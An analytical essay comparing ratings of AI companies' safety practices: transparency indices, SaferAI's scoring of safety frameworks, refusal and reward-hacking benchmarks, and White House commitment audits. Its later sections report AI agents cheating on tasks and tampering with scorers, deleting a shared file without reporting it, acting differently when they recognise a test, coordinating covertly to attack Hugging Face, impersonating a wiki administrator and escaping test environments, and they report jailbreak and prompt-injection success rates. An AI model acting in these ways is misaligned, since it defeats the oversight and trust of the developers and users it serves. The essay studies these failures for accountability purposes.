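None of the 100 indicators is specifically about catastrophic risk, but on a fairly generous reading, 20 relate to it. Eleven of these relate to it directly. Ten cover risks and mitigations, including a mitigation indicator on theft of model weights, and one covers risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would delay or change a release. The other nine are less closely related and cover rewards for finding flaws, the reporting of flaws, legal protection for researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, testing with governments after release, oversight bodies, whistleblowers and commitments to governments.

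Others might count differently. The indicator on how a company divides its computing power among its teams arguably belongs on the list, since the answer would show how much goes to safety work. But most of the remaining indicators cover things like the name of a web crawler, the pay of data workers or the largest corporate customers. These matter for copyright, labour rights and competition, but have hardly any bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

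A company can also earn these points without studying any catastrophic risk. IBM and Anthropic each got one point for risk evaluation. IBM reported results for seven harms: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. "Harmful information" might include some instructions for making weapons, but none of the seven covers a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

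The total score can therefore be a poor guide even to how much a company discloses about risk. Writer's total is more than twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points on risks and mitigations and Writer earned four. OpenAI and Anthropic tie on those ten indicators, although their totals are 11 points apart. Google, with the fifth-highest total, got only three, perhaps partly because it was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI notes that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

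### The fall from 58 to 40

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results as a decline in transparency, with the average score falling from 58 to 40. That drop is easier to interpret after looking at the earlier editions.

In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on the public information they could find. The average was 37, and the top score was Meta's 54. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include new disclosures. The average rose to 58, across 14 developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise. Some of this information only clarified existing practice, as when several companies stated that they did not use human labour to create training data, so the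 higher scores do not necessarily mean that companies changed how they worked.

For the 2025 index, the researchers left only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Five developers left the index and four joined. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM.

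About two thirds of the 17-point drop in the average score came from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, so their departure lowered the overall average by about three points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 in 2025 and lowered it by another 8.5. The nine companies in both editions also fell, from an average of about 55 to 49.

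The remaining fall among the nine companies is five or six points, on indicators that the researchers had deliberately made stricter. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped writing their own reports. The average score of the seven that wrote their own in both years fell by less than two points, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five. Since the indicators were stricter, a nearly stable average could even mean that these companies' transparency improved slightly.

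Large changes at individual companies are more informative. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5 and Google by 6. Companies gained almost ten points on average just by responding to their draft scores, so falls of this size could easily come from the new indicators or from how much effort a company put into its responses. The falls of 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral are harder to explain this way.

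Mistral's score fell the most, but Meta's fall is better evidence of a new reluctance to disclose. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers compiled the report, and it covered Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral did become less open, but both changes would tend to lower its score even if it were no more reluctant to disclose. Meta wrote its own report both times and kept releasing its weights. It never published a technical report for Llama 4, and it dropped the kind of description of prohibited model behaviour that it had given for Llama 2.

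Even in Meta's case, a lost point doesn't always mean the company disclosed much less. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it used 16,000 chips of a named type. For Llama 4 it named the chips and gave the total hours they ran, but not how many it used, so it lost the point for hardware.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing specific information. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and described in some detail how it enforced its usage policy. In 2025 it did not name a provider and said much less about enforcement. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and its energy use, although it still came third. Counting such losses across the nine unchanged indicators would give the cleanest measure of the trend. Wan and colleagues make this comparison but give only examples, without totals.

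The choice of starting year also matters. The six companies that appear in all three editions average about seven points higher in the latest one than in 2023. Meta fell from first to last among the six, and OpenAI from second to second-last. Transparency has probably fallen at those two companies, but the 17-point headline drop is weak evidence that it has fallen across the industry.

### Disclosure and safety

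The argument for scoring disclosure is that outsiders need information about a company's safety work to judge it. A company may report that its model failed to help novices make a weapon, but the result means little unless others know how the company ran the test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities and who checked the work. Outsiders also need disclosure to check whether companies keep their promises. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about doing so, so nobody outside could tell whether they had kept the promise.

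Disclosure also helps other raters. If a company answered more of the transparency index's questions, the Future of Life Institute could more easily tell whether it has bad practices or just hasn't disclosed what it does. When a company publishes a specific claim, an employee, a journalist or a court can also contradict it. Stanford HAI calls sharing this information a public good and presents it as a basis for oversight, a weaker claim than saying that transparent companies are safe.

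The total score is a poor proxy for safety, most obviously because its top scorers do not build frontier models. IBM reported spending about $10 million to build its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million on the final training run, and Writer reported spending $7–8 million on its model. Small models made for businesses are less likely to have dangerous capabilities, and their makers often have less to disclose. For example, the index gives a point for naming the products whose user data a company trains on. IBM earned it by stating that it doesn't use its customers' prompts, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. Anthropic trains on data from users who opt in, and it lost the point because it did not specify which products the data came from.

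Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index also appear in the AI Safety Index, and they average 30 points. The other five average 57, even though Midjourney is among them. Wan and colleagues likewise find that companies disclose least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. An industry made up entirely of companies like IBM would be more transparent and also less dangerous, but for reasons that have little to do with transparency.

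Scores also differ greatly depending on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of this gap exists because open companies are more willing to write reports. To test for that, the researchers looked at six indicators based on public material, such as published weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the rest averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so writing the report probably raises the score itself. A company with policy staff to spare can therefore gain points without making its models any safer, though the public does get the information.

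Earning full marks on a few indicators could conflict with safety. A company gets the point for reproducible risk evaluations only if it releases the code and prompts for all of them. Anthropic declined, partly because some of its tests contain dangerous information and partly because published tests can end up in training data and become useless. These are good reasons, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for similar ones. Releasing a model's weights also earns a point, although people who download them can remove the safeguards.

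Companies also cite security in other cases, not always convincingly. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help rivals and "bad actors" reconstruct its methods, which mixes a commercial worry with a safety one. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs but think companies can describe their protections against theft in the required detail with little or no loss of security. Google and Anthropic both provided that level of detail.

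Anthropic raised a more basic objection, writing that disclosing the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible, and that it was unclear what the number of customers with early access showed about its responsibility. Both complaints seem fair to a reader interested in catastrophic risk, but they would not apply to indicator 50, which covers whether a company can stop an outside tester from publishing unfavorable results. That makes a real difference to how much anyone should trust the tests, and the public did not know the answer for Claude 4.

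## Scores for companies' written safety rules: SaferAI and similar ratings

Stelling and colleagues studied the safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. None of the companies had promised in its framework to always let outside testers publish their findings, so all twelve scored zero on that criterion.

SaferAI's rating consists of 65 checks on what companies have committed to in writing. The wording of these safety frameworks increasingly has legal consequences. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its latest index. Regulators can do little with a framework if it is too vague to show when the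 company has broken it.

### From a sentence to a score

SaferAI groups its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it would notice that a model is approaching that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

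Much of SaferAI's approach comes from nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have long used risk officers and internal auditors. But the criteria follow SaferAI's own adaptation of those practices, set out in a 2025 paper by its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues. A company with a different idea of good risk management may therefore score badly even if it works carefully.

The second dimension has the most jargon, so an invented example helps show how its parts fit together. Suppose a company worries that its model could help novices make a known pathogen. It first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. In this example, the tolerance is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone uses the model in an attack that kills more than a hundred people.

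The company then needs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. It might measure the share of novices who complete a harmless practice version of the lab work with the model's help, and set the threshold at 30 percent. The company estimates that at that level, about 20 people a year would try to misuse the model, and each would have a 1 in 200 chance of carrying out an attack if nothing stopped them. The chance of an attack in a given year is then about 10 percent, a hundred times the tolerance.

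So the safeguards must block at least 99 of every 100 attempts. A key control indicator measures whether they do, and a natural choice is the share of test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safeguards) that succeed, with a threshold of 1 percent. If the company can't get the share that low, it has to withhold the model. It also has to keep the calculation up to date. If the number of people trying rises to 40 a year, the same safeguards leave twice the accepted risk, even though the model hasn't changed.

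None of the twelve frameworks contains a complete chain like this. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for numerical thresholds on risk indicators, because they rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scores above 10% for numerical thresholds on its safeguards against misuse. Nine score 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as a rise in the number of attackers.

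SaferAI's researchers give each criterion 0% if a company doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% in between. One criterion is whether a company has defined a risk tolerance for every kind of risk, at least in words. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI is more exact about misuse, specifying more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it got only 50% because it sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining what that means.

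A company also loses points for writing that it "may" do something rather than that it "will", because "may" doesn't commit it to anything. Wording isn't the only factor, though. On halting development, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and it gets 50%. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest danger level but also gets 50%, having lost points for not covering the withdrawal of a model it has already released.

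The Future of Life Institute (2025) reprinted part of SaferAI's July 2025 scoring, which shows how the criteria add up. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and decision-making makes up a quarter of risk governance. Decision-making has four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic got 25% for assigning each risk to a responsible person, 0% for a risk committee of managers, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 75% for its procedures when something goes wrong, for an average of 44%. A perfect score on one of these criteria adds about 1.6 points to a company's overall result.

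### Twelve frameworks, none above 34%

The scores below come from the March 2026 version of the study. The last column is the average of the first three dimensions, leaving out governance.

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
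| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 7% |
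| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 43% |

SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, so these are no longer its latest scores. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all issued newer frameworks than the ones in the study. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a policy from May 2025.

Some of the new versions address SaferAI's criticisms. Google DeepMind lost points because it mostly used a single danger level for each risk, and its April 2026 version adds a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta's new framework sets numerical thresholds for cyberattack tests. Anthropic has added more detailed danger levels but dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so its score could have moved either way.

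Anthropic led OpenAI by only one point, averaging 34.25 across the four dimensions to OpenAI's 33.25. The lead comes entirely from governance, without which OpenAI would be ahead by about 33 to 29. OpenAI would also come first if governance counted for less than 19 percent of the total and the other three dimensions were weighted equally.

A little extra text in OpenAI's policy could also have changed the ranking. OpenAI scored 0% for a risk committee of managers, while G42 scored 90%. With the July 2025 weights, a commitment as good as G42's would have added 1.4 points to OpenAI's overall score, probably enough for first place. Stelling and colleagues also give OpenAI 39% for governance in one passage but 35% in their table. With 39%, OpenAI would tie exactly for first place.

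The scorers' judgement can shift results by more than the gap between the two leaders. OpenAI has not changed its framework since April 2025, but its scores have changed. Its governance score fell from 38% in July 2025 to 35% by March 2026 in SaferAI's ratings. Over the same period, its risk identification score rose from 27%, as listed on a companion sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), to 32%, and the score for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model rose from 50% to 75%.

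SaferAI's researchers reviewed their scores for consistency across all twelve companies, which probably explains the changes. The newer scores may well be fairer, but if the same text can gain five points in a dimension within a year, a gap of one or two points between companies is very weak evidence that one has better rules than the other.

Larger gaps between scores are more reliable. OpenAI scores higher than Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI in all four dimensions, so no weighting could rank any of those three above it.

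### What the frameworks leave out

Companies score lowest on having a process to find kinds of risk they haven't already named. Eight of the twelve score 0%, and the other four score 10%. SaferAI wants companies to commit to open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a predefined list.

Companies have done more than this in the past. Anthropic described such testing in a 2022 research paper, and an early version of OpenAI's framework set up a team effort to find new categories of risk. OpenAI has since dropped that effort from its framework. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the testing, so SaferAI gave the company no credit for it.

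Safeguards against a model acting outside its developer's control score almost as low, with a median of 6% and a high of 30%, for OpenAI. OpenAI lists properties that would make a misaligned model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but doesn't explain how it would measure them. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches".

Nobody has solved this problem, but companies could still promise to have a solution before their models reach a certain level of capability. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had made such a promise.

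Frameworks score much higher for describing how a company will decide than for giving anyone the power to object. Nine of the twelve companies score at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. But seven score 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is also 0%.

Anthropic is the only company with a clearly equivalent position, a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer also approves decisions to train and release models, so it is unclear whether the job is to check those decisions or to make them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scores 90% as an advisory committee, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

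Outside checks can be narrow. Anthropic scored 75% for committing to a review by an outside party about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its own steps, without judging whether those steps had made the model safe. G42 scored higher, at 90%, because it promises both annual outside audits and expert advice on its tests and safeguards.

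### How much better could a framework be?

The peer ceiling of 51% is almost three times the median. In principle, any company could reach it without inventing new practices. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Amazon, for example, spends nearly three pages on how it would protect its models from theft, including the encryption standards it uses. Naver commits to testing its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

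Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation is more convincing for some criteria than for others. A promise to halt development at a dangerous level of capability is easy to make if a company's models are far from that level, but Naver's testing schedule would take effort every three months, provided the company keeps to it.

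The paper also compares the ceilings of the four dimensions. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. The paper suggests that good governance practices already exist, since banks and airlines have used them for years, but that most AI companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is 28% and the median is 17%, so the necessary methods may not exist yet.

The ceiling for risk analysis seems to be wrong. It equals OpenAI's score in that dimension, which should be possible only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion there, but several did. G42 got 90% for describing how well it would secure its models at each danger level, while OpenAI got 10%. Google DeepMind got 50% for monitoring changes in outside risk, while OpenAI got no more than 10%.

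The true ceiling for risk analysis must therefore be higher than 28%, and every four points added to it would raise the overall ceiling by one. Companies could gain more by copying one another, and the two dimensions differ less, than the study suggests. Some methods are probably still missing. Even a correct ceiling would include at most 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse.

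### Promises and practice

SaferAI's method scores what companies write instead of what they do, which is the most obvious objection to it. A careful company with a short framework can score below a careless one with a long framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that public ratings may tempt companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They also argue that although detailed promises may expose a company to lawsuits, this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

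This is a good defence of scoring the text, as long as readers remember that SaferAI's researchers saw and scored only the text. The scale makes that harder to remember because its descriptions refer to "implementation". Semafor, reporting on the July 2025 edition in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), told readers that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way. In fact, a company could get 100% on a criterion without ever carrying out what it had written.

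SaferAI also mostly checks whether a company has committed to a process, and can't tell whether the process is any good. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would pass. It can promise an outside audit but hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. The authors write that they would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work to detect either problem.

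In 2024, SaferAI still counted research papers and system cards, which gave it at least some evidence of what companies do in practice. It later left them out, partly because system cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to score consistently. Using narrower evidence makes the comparison between companies fairer but the score less informative about any single company, especially one like Google DeepMind, which does a lot of safety research but makes few firm commitments.

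Scoring text still requires judgement. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a model's release. Stelling and colleagues criticise this phrase as discretionary, but they also quote it to justify giving Google DeepMind 75%, the best score of any company, for checking that its safeguards keep working. They concede that reasonable people might score the same passage differently. Outsiders can find cases like this only because Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning.

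G42's third place is harder to interpret because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. SaferAI would naturally have recommended the practices it considers important, and those same practices earn points under its criteria. For instance, G42 is the only company with a score of 90% for having a risk committee of managers. If governance were excluded, G42 would fall from third place to fifth.

Nobody outside SaferAI checked the scores before publication. Still, the effect on the study as a whole is small. The median stays at 18% without G42, and removing G42's risk committee would lower the peer ceiling by only about one point.

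A company could also complain that SaferAI asks for things nobody knows how to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list unanswered questions about how to quantify the risks of advanced AI. Two of its authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also worked on SaferAI's study, which marks companies down for not giving numerical risk estimates.

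Stelling and colleagues answer that they deliberately set an aspirational standard to show how far AI companies are from what the public expects of other dangerous industries. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. That seems reasonable. If no company can show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low, the public should know, even if no company is to blame. But this means a low score on these criteria is weak evidence of negligence, though companies have much less excuse for lacking an auditor or risk committee.

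### Broader and easier yardsticks

Other groups have assessed the same kind of document with fewer or easier criteria. In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades a framework from A to F on seven criteria, including robustness, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that companies can't tell from a word like "robustness" what to change. They expect a framework that scores well on their own 65 criteria to do well on the rubric too, but they didn't test this.

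The rubric can address the main weakness of SaferAI's method, which may give points for a threshold just because it exists. Graders using the rubric have to judge whether a framework is robust, so they can mark down a threshold that is far too high. This also leaves more room for graders to disagree, as with the AI Safety Index.

METR compares the same twelve frameworks without scoring them. It lists what they have in common, such as plans for when to test a model and conditions for halting development. Readers can use METR's comparison to check whether a company has a given type of commitment, and SaferAI's scores to judge how firm it is. For example, SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt development.

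Scores depend heavily on the standard used. In the early review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the best company met 82% of the British government's recommended practices, while the best company in SaferAI's study scored 34%. SaferAI asks for much more than a simple list of practices does and gives partial credit more sparingly, so the lower score doesn't mean that company policies have become less than half as good. SaferAI's percentages are useful mainly for comparing companies and for finding specific promises that a company has not made.

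## Tests of models and records of conduct

SaferAI's researchers score companies' promises without knowing whether the companies keep them. Outsiders can learn more about what a company actually does by testing the models it sells, comparing its conduct with its promises, or auditing its work from inside the company. Tests are now common, but records of conduct are patchy and independent audits of frontier developers have barely begun.

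### Refusing and cheating

Two ratings based on tests appeared on 1 December 2026, and they measure quite different things.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested how well 56 models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a score based on refusals alone would rank a model that refused everything first. The firm therefore averages the rate of refusing harmful requests and the rate of answering harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.

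The choice of weights can also change how models rank. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 95 percent and answers 80 percent. If refusals count for two thirds of a weighted average, the helpful model leads 90.0 to 89.3. If they count for three quarters, the cautious model leads by half a point.

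The score comes from five tests. Four adapt public benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. The firm started with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harm to children, and left deception, bias and the theft of models for later versions. It tested open-weight models without extra safety filters, since a determined attacker would run them that way.

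Artificial Analysis introduces its index by citing recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing a goal. Refusal tests are little help with this danger, because the model may take a harmful step that no user asked for.

One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. The benchmark runs agents through each of 25 scenarios several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

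Gray Swan has results for 20 models. The table combines its own published figures with those that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
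| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test clearly separates it from Grok 4.7 but only barely from Gemini 4 Neon.

Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google DeepMind's range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Anyone turning these results into a company grade has to decide whether to count the newest model, the most widely used one or the worst. Press summaries can obscure such differences. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models did worst. As a group, open models did badly on cheating, but closed models had the two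 worst results.

The ranking is different on another Gray Swan benchmark, which covers indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, according to Faisal. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against weapons misuse. For biological weapons, the success rate is 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can keep trying, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of getting through within about 24 attempts on Astra and about 11 on Neon. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found the safeguards weaken under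 sustained pressure.

The four benchmark collections in the AI Safety Index's Current Harms domain cover a wider range of topics. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stanford's HELM Safety tests fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour, and its AIR-Bench follows categories from government rules and company policies. TrustLLM adds ethics. The collection from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, includes tests of honesty under pressure and of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Grok 4.3 did at least as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four collections, yet a later version of Grok cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. These are different versions, and answering test questions well is also a different skill from behaving well on a long task.

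Some companies' safeguards are much harder to break than others'. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that reliably breaking the safeguards would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 but more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a newsletter from late 2025, the Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 had found that the model tended to recognise when it was being tested. If a model cheats less when it suspects a test, its cheating rate depends partly on how realistic the test is. Keeping the test questions private doesn't solve this problem.

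### Who is behind the tests

Testers do not have to trust a company's account of its own models, but they have ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it wrote with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its partners helped identify which harms to prioritize. Nvidia, Microsoft and several other supporters, including AI21 and Naver, make models. Gray Swan is also a supporter, so the two ratings are not entirely separate.

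Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. But it sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results, and the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* mentions that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

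None of this is evidence that anyone adjusted a score, and Nvidia's model got an embarrassing result despite the company's partnership. The best protection against adjusted scores is for others to repeat a test and compare results, which is hard when the questions are private. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and test environment, so outsiders can at least see which scenarios most affect an average.

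### Eight promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores how well the companies kept these commitments. It divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, takes the wording of each from the original text, and looks for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

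| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average is 53 percent. Wang and colleagues give Adobe 36.7 percent in their text, but their published averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50 percent, so the table uses 50.

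OpenAI, the highest-scoring company, still failed some basic indicators. It got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection did, or for having a programme to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic had. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best there, each with two of the three points.

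Vague promises, such as a commitment to "protecting children" that didn't define what this required, were hard to score. Two researchers scoring separately agreed on 76 percent of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point on children for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

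The watermarking commitment raised many scores because it applied only to audio and images, so companies that made no audio or image models automatically met all four indicators. This was worth 13 percentage points, which was Apple's entire score.

A bigger limitation is that the study used only what companies published about themselves. The researchers left out press reports and leaks because they wanted companies to control their own scores. But only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep a promise and still get a zero. A company could also get a point for a practice it had described once and then dropped. The scores therefore measure how well companies documented their promises, and they probably favour large companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove a company had kept them.

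xAI is missing from the study because it never made these commitments, but its release of Grok 4 is a clear example of a company falling short of its own rules. The model came out in July 2025 without the evaluation results that xAI's framework had promised, and the system card followed only in August. A reviewer checking at the end of the year might have counted the promise as kept. For the first weeks, however, people were using a new frontier model whose maker had published no account of its safety tests.

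The case had no effect on xAI's score in SaferAI's study, which rates the text of the framework. A useful record of conduct would list each promise with its deadline and the date the company met it, but no rating does this systematically.

### Incidents at the best-graded companies

The most alarming known incidents of summer 2026 happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the grades were a good guide to conduct, these two companies should have had fewer serious incidents than the rest.

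On 16 July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. A few days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's models had also got out of internal tests and broken into companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that later findings made the OpenAI case look worse and that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

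The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's public models rarely showed this kind of cheating in Gray Swan's results a few months later. Both findings can be true because companies use models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and Gray Swan's benchmark covers released models.

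The AI Safety Index could not have covered the July attack, because its evidence stopped on 3 June. The panel that graded OpenAI could have considered an earlier incident if OpenAI had disclosed it. In May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share messages about their tasks, and some impersonated its administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public learned of it in September.

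Anthropic and OpenAI ranked first and second overall in the index, but both got a D+ in existential safety, a domain that covers how companies monitor the models they use internally. That grade was a warning that the overall ranking did not show. It would not have marked the two companies as worse than the rest, though, since every other company got a lower grade in that domain.

It is hard to check grades against incident counts because companies differ in how much they use their systems, how many incidents they notice and what share they report. Suppose one company, Alder, runs 100 million agent tasks in a year, has one serious incident per million tasks and reports half of them. Another, Birch, runs 10 million tasks, has two serious incidents per million and reports a tenth of them. The public hears of 50 incidents at Alder and 2 at Birch, although Birch's rate of serious incidents per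 task is twice as high.

Frontier developers with the strongest models and the most internal use are probably closer to Alder. The Hugging Face attack became public because an outside victim noticed and announced it. If the agents had tampered only with OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have heard nothing until OpenAI chose to tell them. The lack of reported incidents at Mistral or DeepSeek is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

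It can also be unclear whose failure an incident was. Moody describes agents that created fake identities during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a setup with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. A simple count of incidents would attribute this one to Anthropic alone, even though the institute was running the test.

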